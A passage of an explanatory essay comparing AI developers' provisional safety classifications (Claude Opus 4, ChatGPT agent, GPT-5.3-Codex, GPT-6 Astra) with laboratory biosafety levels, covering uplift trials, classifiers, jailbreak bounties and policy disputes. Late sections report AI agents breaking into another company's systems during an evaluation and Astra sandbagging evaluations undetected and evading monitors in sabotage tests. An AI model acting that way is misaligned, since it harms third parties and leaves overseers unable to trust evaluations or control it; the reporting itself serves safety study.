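The test closest to the threshold itself was an *uplift trial*, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contractors supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic later explained that it wanted evidence from people doing a realistic task, and that the internet was the right comparison because it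 is the easiest alternative to access.

The control group averaged 25 per cent, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Claude Opus 4 group 63 per cent. Anthropic measured uplift as a multiple of the control group's score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 1.53 in an earlier round. Before the trial, the company had estimated that uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

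The trial's small size supports that caution. The averages for the control group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, uplift would have been exactly 2.8 with the same plans from the Opus 4 group. In groups this small, one more or one fewer weak participant could make that difference.

The trial also could not show, on its main measure, that a model was above the upper line of 5, if uplift is simply the average score with the model divided by the control group's average, as Anthropic's figures suggest. The control group averaged 25 per cent and no plan can score above 100 per cent, so uplift could not exceed 4. Anthropic set an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not explain how it measured that. The trial could still show that a model was safely below the lower line.

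The trial also measured only written plans. Real attackers would need materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill, and Anthropic called text-based trials much weaker proxies for that reason. All the participants made critical errors. Even so, few developers had evidence of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers in July 2025, and its *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial only for Anthropic.

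Two longer virology tests measured what the model could do by itself. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte and two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science. Each tested the model on the steps of obtaining a pathogen, including genetic sequence design and laboratory protocols. A score below 0.5 counted towards ruling ASL-3 out, and a score above 0.8 counted towards ruling it in. A score in between meant that more evaluation was needed.

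| Test | Marks set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Out below 0.5; in above 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Out below 0.5; in above 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
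| Expert red-teaming | No fixed mark | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to add harm |

On the first virology task, Claude Opus 4 scored above the threshold for ruling in ASL-3. Anthropic said only that the result raised its level of concern. It did not explain why the score was not conclusive, although one computer-based task is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory. Most of the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from designing sequences, and the protocols improved less.

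Other tests did little to show whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. On 33 questions that Deloitte's specialists wrote about biological weapons, both new models did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18. Anthropic thought the human grading made this test unreliable. On VCT, SecureBio's multiple-choice virology exam with images, experts averaged 22.1 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten them and stayed at ASL-2, so a better score from Claude Opus 4 did not help to separate the models.

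Anthropic called VCT saturated for that reason, meaning that models had outscored the human experts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the word to mean that models are close to a perfect score. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* therefore treats VCT as an exception among multiple-choice tests of this kind, most of which are saturated. A test can still rank models that are well short of a perfect score, but it cannot rule out dangerous capabilities once every new model outscores the experts.

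The experts' opinions probably mattered as much as the scores. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models about the difficult steps in making a weapon (a form of *red-teaming*). Anthropic asked them whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found substantially more risk from Claude Opus 4 at certain steps, although it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested.

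### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Claude Opus 4, but under ASL-2. The models were equally new and went through the same tests, so novelty alone does not explain why their safety levels differ. Their results differed most in the uplift trial, the virology tasks and the red-teaming. Deloitte's testers found that Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

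Anthropic had weaker evidence for leaving Sonnet 4 at the lower level than for raising Opus 4. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation. Participants in its uplift trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision. It relied on a pattern across several tests, none of which would have settled the question alone.

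Anthropic also had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, covers helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources, for example by designing new weapons. An expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with the model and found it about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safety training. On questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41. On four of six computing tasks about pathogens, all the models scored below Anthropic's threshold for concern.

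This rule-out also had gaps. Anthropic had no clear passing mark for the questions on engineering organisms and treated them as weak evidence. Some of the computing tasks had leaked, so a model could score well by finding published answers. Still, the results point the same way, and such flaws matter less when a model is far from the threshold.

### What the ASL-3 safeguards added

The first classifiers left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had seen the warning signs in biology and also expected the largest disasters there. It ran no chemical tests and drew on analysis by British and American government institutes. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tested for nuclear and radiological risk and shared only general results.

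To build the classifiers, Anthropic wrote a document it calls a constitution, which sorts uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but close to dangerous. It then generated artificial questions and answers for each category and used them to train language models to block the harmful ones. The classifiers can stop an answer while Claude Opus 4 is still producing it.

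The classifiers look for long chains of specific questions, because experts told Anthropic that an AI model would help an attacker mainly through repeated assistance over a long period. They are not meant to hide single facts that anyone can find, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was not trying to block every misuse involving biological weapons and had concentrated on those that could cause a pandemic. This narrow focus disrupts fewer legitimate users, and it leaves smaller-scale weapons to the model's refusals and the older safeguards.

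In tests with simple harmful requests, Claude Opus 4 gave harmless answers 98.43 per cent of the time without the new safeguards, slightly less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic attributed part of the difference to the new model's greater ability in biology. The safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran the biology requests. The tests used single questions, though, and a patient attacker would try many approaches.

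The other measures deal with patient attackers. Anthropic offers rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and by the release it had received and fixed one universal jailbreak, for which it paid $25,000. It also reviews conversations afterwards with classifiers that are slower and more powerful than the live ones. These cannot stop an answer, but they can uncover a jailbreak that the live classifiers missed. Outside firms also watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When one turns up, Anthropic generates many variations of it and retrains the classifiers on them, aiming to finish within days or weeks.

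Anthropic can exempt an organisation from some of the blocking if it already has a relationship with the organisation and has checked that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules. Monitoring continues, and Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

Anthropic also tightened security, adding more than 100 new controls to protect the model's weights and other systems. To get a second person's approval for access to the weights, an employee must use a physical key and give a reason, and the approval expires after a limited time. Company computers block software that is not on an approved list. Under the standard, roughly 5 to 10 per cent of a developer's staff should work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent. The standard does not cover state programmes that target the company, and according to Perrigo, Anthropic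 still considered itself vulnerable to them.

### The dispute over earlier commitments

Critics objected within a day or so that Anthropic had met its commitments partly by changing them. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company was now treating a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. Lovely pointed to the first version of the policy, from September 2023, in which Anthropic said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

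A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed the meaning of the levels. Before that, "ASL" had referred to models as well as safeguards. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, and that the policy no longer contained them.

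Both sides were partly right. The policy in force in May 2025 describes the CBRN-4 threshold, so Anthropic had defined when ASL-4 would apply, but it had only promised to describe the ASL-4 safeguards later. Anthropic had also disclosed that it would no longer commit to defining the next level's evaluations in advance, though it did so in the policy's changelog for 31 March 2025, which few customers would read. It called the old approach needlessly complicated because dangerous abilities do not fall into neat groups.

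The change mattered for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had to rule out ASL-4 when it applied ASL-3. Some of the tests it used for this had no clear passing mark. If Anthropic had set the marks in advance, readers could have checked its conclusion against them. Doing so probably would not have changed the conclusion, because the model was far below the CBRN-4 threshold, but it could for a model closer to that threshold.

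The second objection was that Anthropic had weakened its security standard, and the timing makes this objection harder to dismiss. Version 2.1 had excluded from the standard only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, also excluded any "sophisticated insider", defined as an employee who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees without such access. Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, welcomed the protections in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* but accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements".

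Anthropic made the change because, in its view, the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that relatively few employees could steal the weights. It did not say how many.

The argument has some force, since a published jailbreak can reach anyone with an account. But a thief can also publish stolen weights, and nobody can patch a stolen copy. The new standard also does not require protection against the employees with the easiest access to the weights. They still face the approval rule and the limits on outgoing data, so the exclusion weakened Anthropic's promise without removing its defences against them. Anthropic's published material does not make clear whether it could have met the older standard on 22 May. Changing the standard after the release, or well before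 it, would have raised fewer doubts.

Another reply to the critics is that Anthropic never found that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. A reader of Lovely's article asked in a comment whether treating a model *as if* it had reached ASL-3 technically broke any promise. Read literally, Anthropic's promises about what it would do on reaching ASL-3 may not yet apply if it has only acted as though it had reached that level.

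This reply has limited value. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not rule that out, and a provisional classification protects people only if the higher level applies in full. SALS did not relax containment level 3B for viruses that had not yet been shown to need it. If provisional status relaxed the developer's other duties, the developer would also have a reason never to finish the tests. The reply also does not answer the security objection, because the ASL-3 standard is the same for provisional and confirmed models.

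No outside body could settle the dispute. As Perrigo noted, the policy was voluntary, Anthropic judged its own compliance, and the only penalty for breaking it was damage to its reputation. Anthropic defended itself by saying it had a fixed procedure for changes, under which the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body Anthropic set up to hold it to account, before approving them. That procedure does not stop the company from changing a standard shortly before it has to meet it.

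### Suspicion as the trigger

The decision most resembles hospital laboratory practice, where staff take stricter precautions only after a warning sign. Anthropic likewise released new models under ASL-2 unless it had grounds for concern. Claude Sonnet 4's capacity for harm was also unknown, in that nobody had measured what novices would do with it in a real laboratory, but it stayed at ASL-2.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results first led Anthropic to prepare for a dangerous successor, much as a doctor's note naming a suspected disease prepares a laboratory technologist before the specimen arrives. The trial, the virology tasks and the red-teamers then gave Anthropic reasons for concern about Claude Opus 4 itself. Hospital staff can refer a suspicious culture to a reference laboratory. Anthropic had outside testers but no equivalent laboratory, so it had to resolve its own suspicion.

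Like the SALS rule for unidentified viruses, Anthropic's footnote on models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold allows a higher safety level without any warning sign. A model could move to ASL-3 solely because the tests were too weak to show that it didn't need those protections. Claude Opus 4 was not such a case, because its test results had already given Anthropic cause for concern.

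## Precautionary decisions by AI developers after Claude Opus 4

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe harm. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but would apply the High safeguards anyway.

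OpenAI has since made two precautionary decisions about cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind uses a warning system that operates below its thresholds:

| Model and field | What triggered the precaution | When it began | What it added | What became of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025, biology and chemistry | Small gains over models already close to High | At release | Monitoring of all traffic, stricter refusals, account bans | Still open for OpenAI's newest model in September 2026 |
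| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026, cybersecurity | Passing all three of OpenAI's warning tests | At release | Monitoring, rerouting to a weaker model, identity checks for heavy users | Stronger models overtook it before anyone settled it |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026, cybersecurity | Internal test results and expert assessments | During development, four weeks before release | Isolated testing, encrypted weights, monitoring of internal use, limited access | OpenAI confirmed the Critical level after 25 days |
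| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025, cybersecurity | Reaching an alert set below Google's threshold | Before the model reached the threshold | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards | Google judged the model to be below the threshold |

### ChatGPT agent and the problem of small gains

OpenAI did not see as clear a jump with ChatGPT agent as Anthropic had seen from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models on SecureBio's virology questions. It did best of the models tested at finding errors in published laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median of 42 per cent for scientists with PhDs.

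Eight staff members at SecureBio, an outside tester, judged the agent to be roughly as capable as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it did better. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, which o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most. Its mistakes could still delay a partly experienced attacker by months.

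OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of such gains. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it argued that several increases that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. Any rule that compares a new model only with the one before it can miss this accumulation, because each step may be too small to trigger the rule. The SALS code for relatives of BSL-4 viruses has less of this problem because it compares a new virus with a known dangerous agent. AI developers have no model confirmed to be dangerous in biology to use as a fixed reference, so they have to keep checking against a written threshold.

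The safeguards applied from the model's release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on *dual-use* topics, which could serve either medicine or an attacker. A fast classifier passes content about biology to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous content. OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

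An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. OpenAI was less open about protecting the model from theft. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review posted the following week, noted that the company had not said whether it had put the security controls for High in place. The system card mentions extra controls to stop anyone stealing a version that does not refuse requests, but does not say whether these meet the framework's standard.

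### GPT-5.3-Codex and the three warning tests

In its November 2025 system card for the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI placed the model below its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected capabilities to keep rising quickly. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The threshold covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

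OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and set a passing mark, called a canary threshold. Like most of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, these tests could rule a model out of the higher level but could not show that it belonged there.

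GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all the tests. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On the consistency test, in which models find and exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it was not consistent enough, so this small gain may have mattered a great deal.

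Other evidence suggested that the new model might not belong at High. The security company Irregular tested a nearly final version and found it better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86 per cent against 68) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72 against 75). The new model solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. OpenAI also acknowledged that its own simulated networks lacked the defenders and clutter of real networks.

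OpenAI handled the same level differently in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it withheld detailed dual-use help from ordinary users and planned to give it only to vetted customers. In cybersecurity, it gave logged-in users access to advanced abilities by default and required identity checks from those who often used the riskiest functions. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so a general block would have kept the model from the people OpenAI most wanted to help. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors also send high-risk requests to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Anthropic's policy had listed the same measure as a stopgap for developers whose full safeguards were not ready.

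OpenAI's public descriptions of the decision did not quite match. The company wrote that it could not be certain the model had High abilities, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). A reader who saw only Altman's post would think OpenAI had found that the model had High abilities, when the company was acting as a precaution.

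### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind tries to act before it has to make a judgment like OpenAI's. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, its equivalent of capability thresholds, and sets alert thresholds well below them. If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes the models it builds before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level.

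In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level but had triggered the alert for Google's first cybersecurity level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. An alert is weaker than a provisional classification because the model stays at its ordinary level while the developer prepares for a successor that may need a higher one. Anthropic did much the same after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it had no formal alert.

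The method depends on a good estimate of how much a model can improve between tests. If the estimate is too low, a model can pass both the alert level and the critical level between two tests, and the developer learns of the danger before its safeguards are ready. OpenAI came close to this with Astra, when test results changed the company's assessment within days.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

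A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model that can instead devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal, also qualifies.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring all uses in which the model could act through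 software tools, including in training and evaluation.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company's evidence had grown. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On the new test, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

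These results are much closer to the threshold than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had measured in biology. A working exploit against a real browser directly demonstrates a dangerous ability, whereas a score on a virology exam is only indirect evidence of one. Cybersecurity testers can run a real attack on an isolated computer, but biologists have no safe equivalent, which probably explains why OpenAI settled the cyber question in less than a month.

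The designation still involved judgment. The definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI describes expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system, and did not explain how many systems it considered enough. Because OpenAI was assigning the higher level, interpreting its evidence generously did not weaken the safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. With stronger model-level defences, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

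### When the precaution begins

A laboratory following the 1978 SALS rule handled an unidentified virus at level 3B from the first attempt to isolate it. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI introduced its High safeguards with the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. By then, staff and outside experts had worked with the models, sometimes using versions that did not refuse dangerous requests. A laboratory doing the same would grow a virus, study it for weeks and tighten its precautions just before sending samples to other institutions.

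Waiting until release to take precautions was partly justified while developers worried mainly about misuse by customers. The public cannot use an unreleased model, and outsiders can get it mainly by stealing it. An unidentified virus can infect the first person who opens the tube, so a laboratory needs precautions before anyone handles it.

That justification fails for a model that can attack computer systems by itself, because it can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI saw this in July 2026, when its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI afterwards paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and strengthened its controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's framework requires safeguards for the internal use of a model with Astra's abilities.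 OpenAI guards against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model.

OpenAI took the precaution about four weeks sooner than in the earlier cases and extended it to its own staff's work. Employees could not use Astra widely as a coding agent until it had passed alignment tests and completed a period of restricted use. A monitor's alarm goes to people who can stop the task.

Astra's provisional classification still came after a warning sign. OpenAI had to pause some activities because they were already running without the new controls. Similarly, staff at the Toronto hospital laboratory pull a patient's plates out of the machine after seeing a suspicious rod-shaped bacterium under the microscope.

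OpenAI went further when it held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for the environment in which they would run. It restarted the main run on 28 August, four days before it classified Astra as Critical. Nobody could yet have measured these versions' capabilities, so OpenAI based its precautions on the model they would descend from, as virologists do with new relatives of BSL-4 viruses. Among the cases here, this is the closest an AI developer has come to containing an unknown model from the start. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls during the pause.

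Starting earlier does not remove another difference between containing a model and containing a virus. The filter in a safety cabinet works the same way whichever virus is inside, but OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and a more capable model can have more control over that text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Astra to follow constraints on how it wrote its reasoning. Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples, against 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

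OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to. The model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks. In other tests it respected security restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI did not conclude that it would evade monitoring of its own accord. The finding still matters for provisional classification, because a developer that relies on low scores to rule out a dangerous ability needs to know that the model was trying to do well.

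### Anthropic's policy after February 2026

While OpenAI was applying its thresholds to new models, Anthropic rewrote the policy under which it had classified Claude Opus 4. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised from the start to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 2.2 also required it to apply the ASL-3 standard to any model that it could not rule out as needing it.

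Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and *Risk Reports* with provisions for external review. The AI Safety Levels (ASLs) moved to an appendix. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When a model's danger is uncertain, the policy now relies less on a rule with a fixed consequence and more on an argument that the company makes and outsiders can examine.

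An argument can cover more than a pass mark can, including safeguards that no standard anticipated, but it is harder to hold a company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz identified flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

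Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones that could be far more destructive. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 originally focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since version 3.3, in May 2026, a model meets CB-2 only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

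Anthropic called the new wording of the CB-2 threshold a clarification, but it appears harder to meet, since a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best specialist in the field. If so, a model that was close to the old threshold could be further from the new one without any change in its abilities, and ruling out CB-2 before May 2026 does not mean quite the same thing as ruling it out afterwards.

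In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic judges that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In May 2025 the company could not say whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the corresponding lower threshold. For its newest model, the harder judgment is whether it has reached CB-2.

### Whether "treated as" still means provisional

OpenAI continues to describe its biology level as a precaution. In the system card for the reasoning version of GPT-5, in August 2025, it used nearly the same words as it had for ChatGPT agent a month earlier. It later continued this treatment for GPT-5.3-Codex, as it had for the rest of the series. In the September 2026 card for Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model should "precautionarily be treated as High" and that studies in real laboratories might change this. It also wrote in that card that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology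 and chemistry.

The evidence behind the designation remains indirect. Astra exceeded OpenAI's marks on three of four tests of practical biological knowledge:

| Test | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
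| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that a cautious model does not look less capable than it is. Astra scored above the mark on the tacit-knowledge test only because of this choice. OpenAI thinks this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. OpenAI had more reason to keep Astra below Critical in biology, because the model missed the marks on all four tests for that level. But those marks are preliminary, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

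Independent evidence is also inconclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve their success. In a separate study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

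OpenAI's biology level is therefore formally provisional, since the company has named evidence that could lower it, but it has lasted 14 months and passed from one model to the next. Something similar happened to the viruses that SALS kept at BSL-3 because laboratories had too little experience with them. However, a virus changes little while researchers study it, so a result obtained after five years still applies to the stored sample. By the time a trial of one AI model is complete, its developer has usually released a more capable one, so a result that cleared ChatGPT agent would not clear Astra.

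## What evidence confirms or lowers a provisional level

OpenAI still lacks the evidence that would confirm or lower its provisional safety level for biology. Biologists have lowered the level for several dangerous viruses. In the clearest cases, they could do this because they had vaccinated the staff or weakened the virus, not because they had shown it was harmless.

### Vaccinated staff and weakened viruses

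Junín virus causes Argentine hemorrhagic fever and used to be a BSL-4 agent. Under the 2005 recommendations that UNC reproduces, a laboratory may handle it at BSL-3 if it has vaccinated everyone at risk and filters its exhaust air. The virus is still just as dangerous to unvaccinated people, so the lower level applies only while the laboratory meets both conditions.

SALS similarly moved the four Central European tick-borne encephalitis viruses (Absettarov, Hanzalova, Hypr and Kumlinge) from BSL-4 to BSL-3 for immunized staff, because they are more than 98 per cent identical genetically and one vaccine protects against all of them. Russian spring-summer encephalitis virus, a close relative, stayed at BSL-4 because nobody had established that the vaccine worked against it.

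SALS allows laboratories to handle six vaccine strains of BSL-3 and BSL-4 viruses at BSL-2, because researchers have firmly established that these strains are weaker. They include 17-D, the yellow fever vaccine strain, and Candid #1, the Junín vaccine strain. Work with Junín virus can therefore require BSL-4 if staff are unvaccinated, BSL-3 if they are vaccinated and the exhaust is filtered, or BSL-2 if the strain is Candid #1.

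According to the recommendations, large amounts or high concentrations of any virus can overwhelm the immunity a vaccine gives. A laboratory that produces even a BSL-2 virus in bulk has to reassess the risk and may need BSL-3 practices.

### Testing for SARS-CoV-2 and growing it

The type of work also determined the level for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. In early 2020 no laboratory had a record of working with it, yet hospitals around the world had to start testing for it at once. CDC advised laboratories that they could run routine diagnostic tests at BSL-2 but should grow the virus only at BSL-3. An EU directive of June 2020 placed the virus in Risk Group 3 and requires at least level 2 for diagnostic work that does not grow the virus, and level 3 for work that does.

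Growing a virus multiplies it, whereas a genetic test on a swab usually begins with chemicals that destroy it. CDC and NIH also recommend different levels for specimens and cultures of some bacteria. For the *Brucella* species that cause disease, the *Agent Summary Statements* of BMBL recommend BSL-2 for routine handling of clinical specimens and BSL-3 for any culture. For the glanders bacterium, they recommend BSL-2 for first plating a specimen and BSL-3 for any suspect culture that grows from it.

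The EU directive put its split for SARS-CoV-2 into a standing list of biological agents, so the split did not lapse when WHO declared the global emergency over in May 2023. The directive predates the vaccines and makes no allowance for immunized staff. A COVID-19 vaccine would be weaker grounds for lowering the level than the Junín vaccine, because it does not reliably prevent infection and an infected worker can pass the virus on.

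The most recent reviews still support matching precautions to the activity. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening patient safety through biosafety and infection prevention measures during COVID-19*, drew on 102 publications and guidance documents and concluded that safe practice depends on the specific clinical or laboratory task. They also describe how doctors relaxed one precaution as evidence came in. Early in the pandemic, doctors avoided giving patients high-flow oxygen through the nose because of concern that it would spread the virus through the air. Later studies supported weighing the benefit to the patient against the ventilation and protective equipment in the room, rather than avoiding the treatment for that reason alone.

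Gao and colleagues caution against relying on a single good result. For example, ultraviolet light can kill microbes on a used respirator, but this does not show that the respirator still filters air or fits tightly against the face. Someone who wants to reuse it needs separate evidence of disinfection, filtration and fit.

### The difficulty in code IE

Many viruses have no vaccine and no weakened strain, so a decision to lower their safety level has to rest on laboratory experience. For a virus coded IE (insufficient experience), that means experience at low containment, which laboratories cannot gain if they follow the code.

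Simple statistics show why experience at BSL-3 is a poor substitute. If nobody falls ill after a number of exposures, the highest infection rate still consistent with the record (at 95 per cent confidence) is roughly

highest plausible infection rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of exposures

If 300 exposures on the open bench cause no infections, that suggests the risk is at most about 1 per cent per exposure. But if the cabinets and filters at BSL-3 prevent 99 of every 100 exposures, 300 procedures there involve only about three exposures, and three exposures without an infection are consistent with a risk above 60 per cent. Laboratories would then need some 30,000 procedures at BSL-3 to learn as much as from 300 on the open bench.

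SALS can avoid this problem by using evidence that does not require anyone to relax precautions first, such as records of work done before the virus was rated. Those records can support a lower level even if people became infected. Under code A3, SALS keeps a virus at BSL-2 when laboratories have extensive experience with it and the infections staff caught through the air were mild.

Genetic relatedness is another source of evidence. Under code A7, for instance, a virus can share the BSL-2 rating of a group of close relatives. But close relatives can differ in ways that matter, so SALS did not assume that the Central European vaccine would protect against the Russian virus.

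Animal studies can provide evidence about severity. BSL-2 arenaviruses, relatives of Junín and Lassa viruses, do not make laboratory animals, including primates, acutely ill, and are not known to cause serious acute disease in people. But workers who handled high concentrations of one of them, Pichinde virus, often became infected through the air, so SALS strongly recommends BSL-3 for high concentrations of these viruses.

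For *chimeric* viruses, which researchers build from the genes of two or more viruses, UNC sets out what a laboratory should examine before it chooses a level:

- how well the new virus grows in cells and animals compared with its parents;
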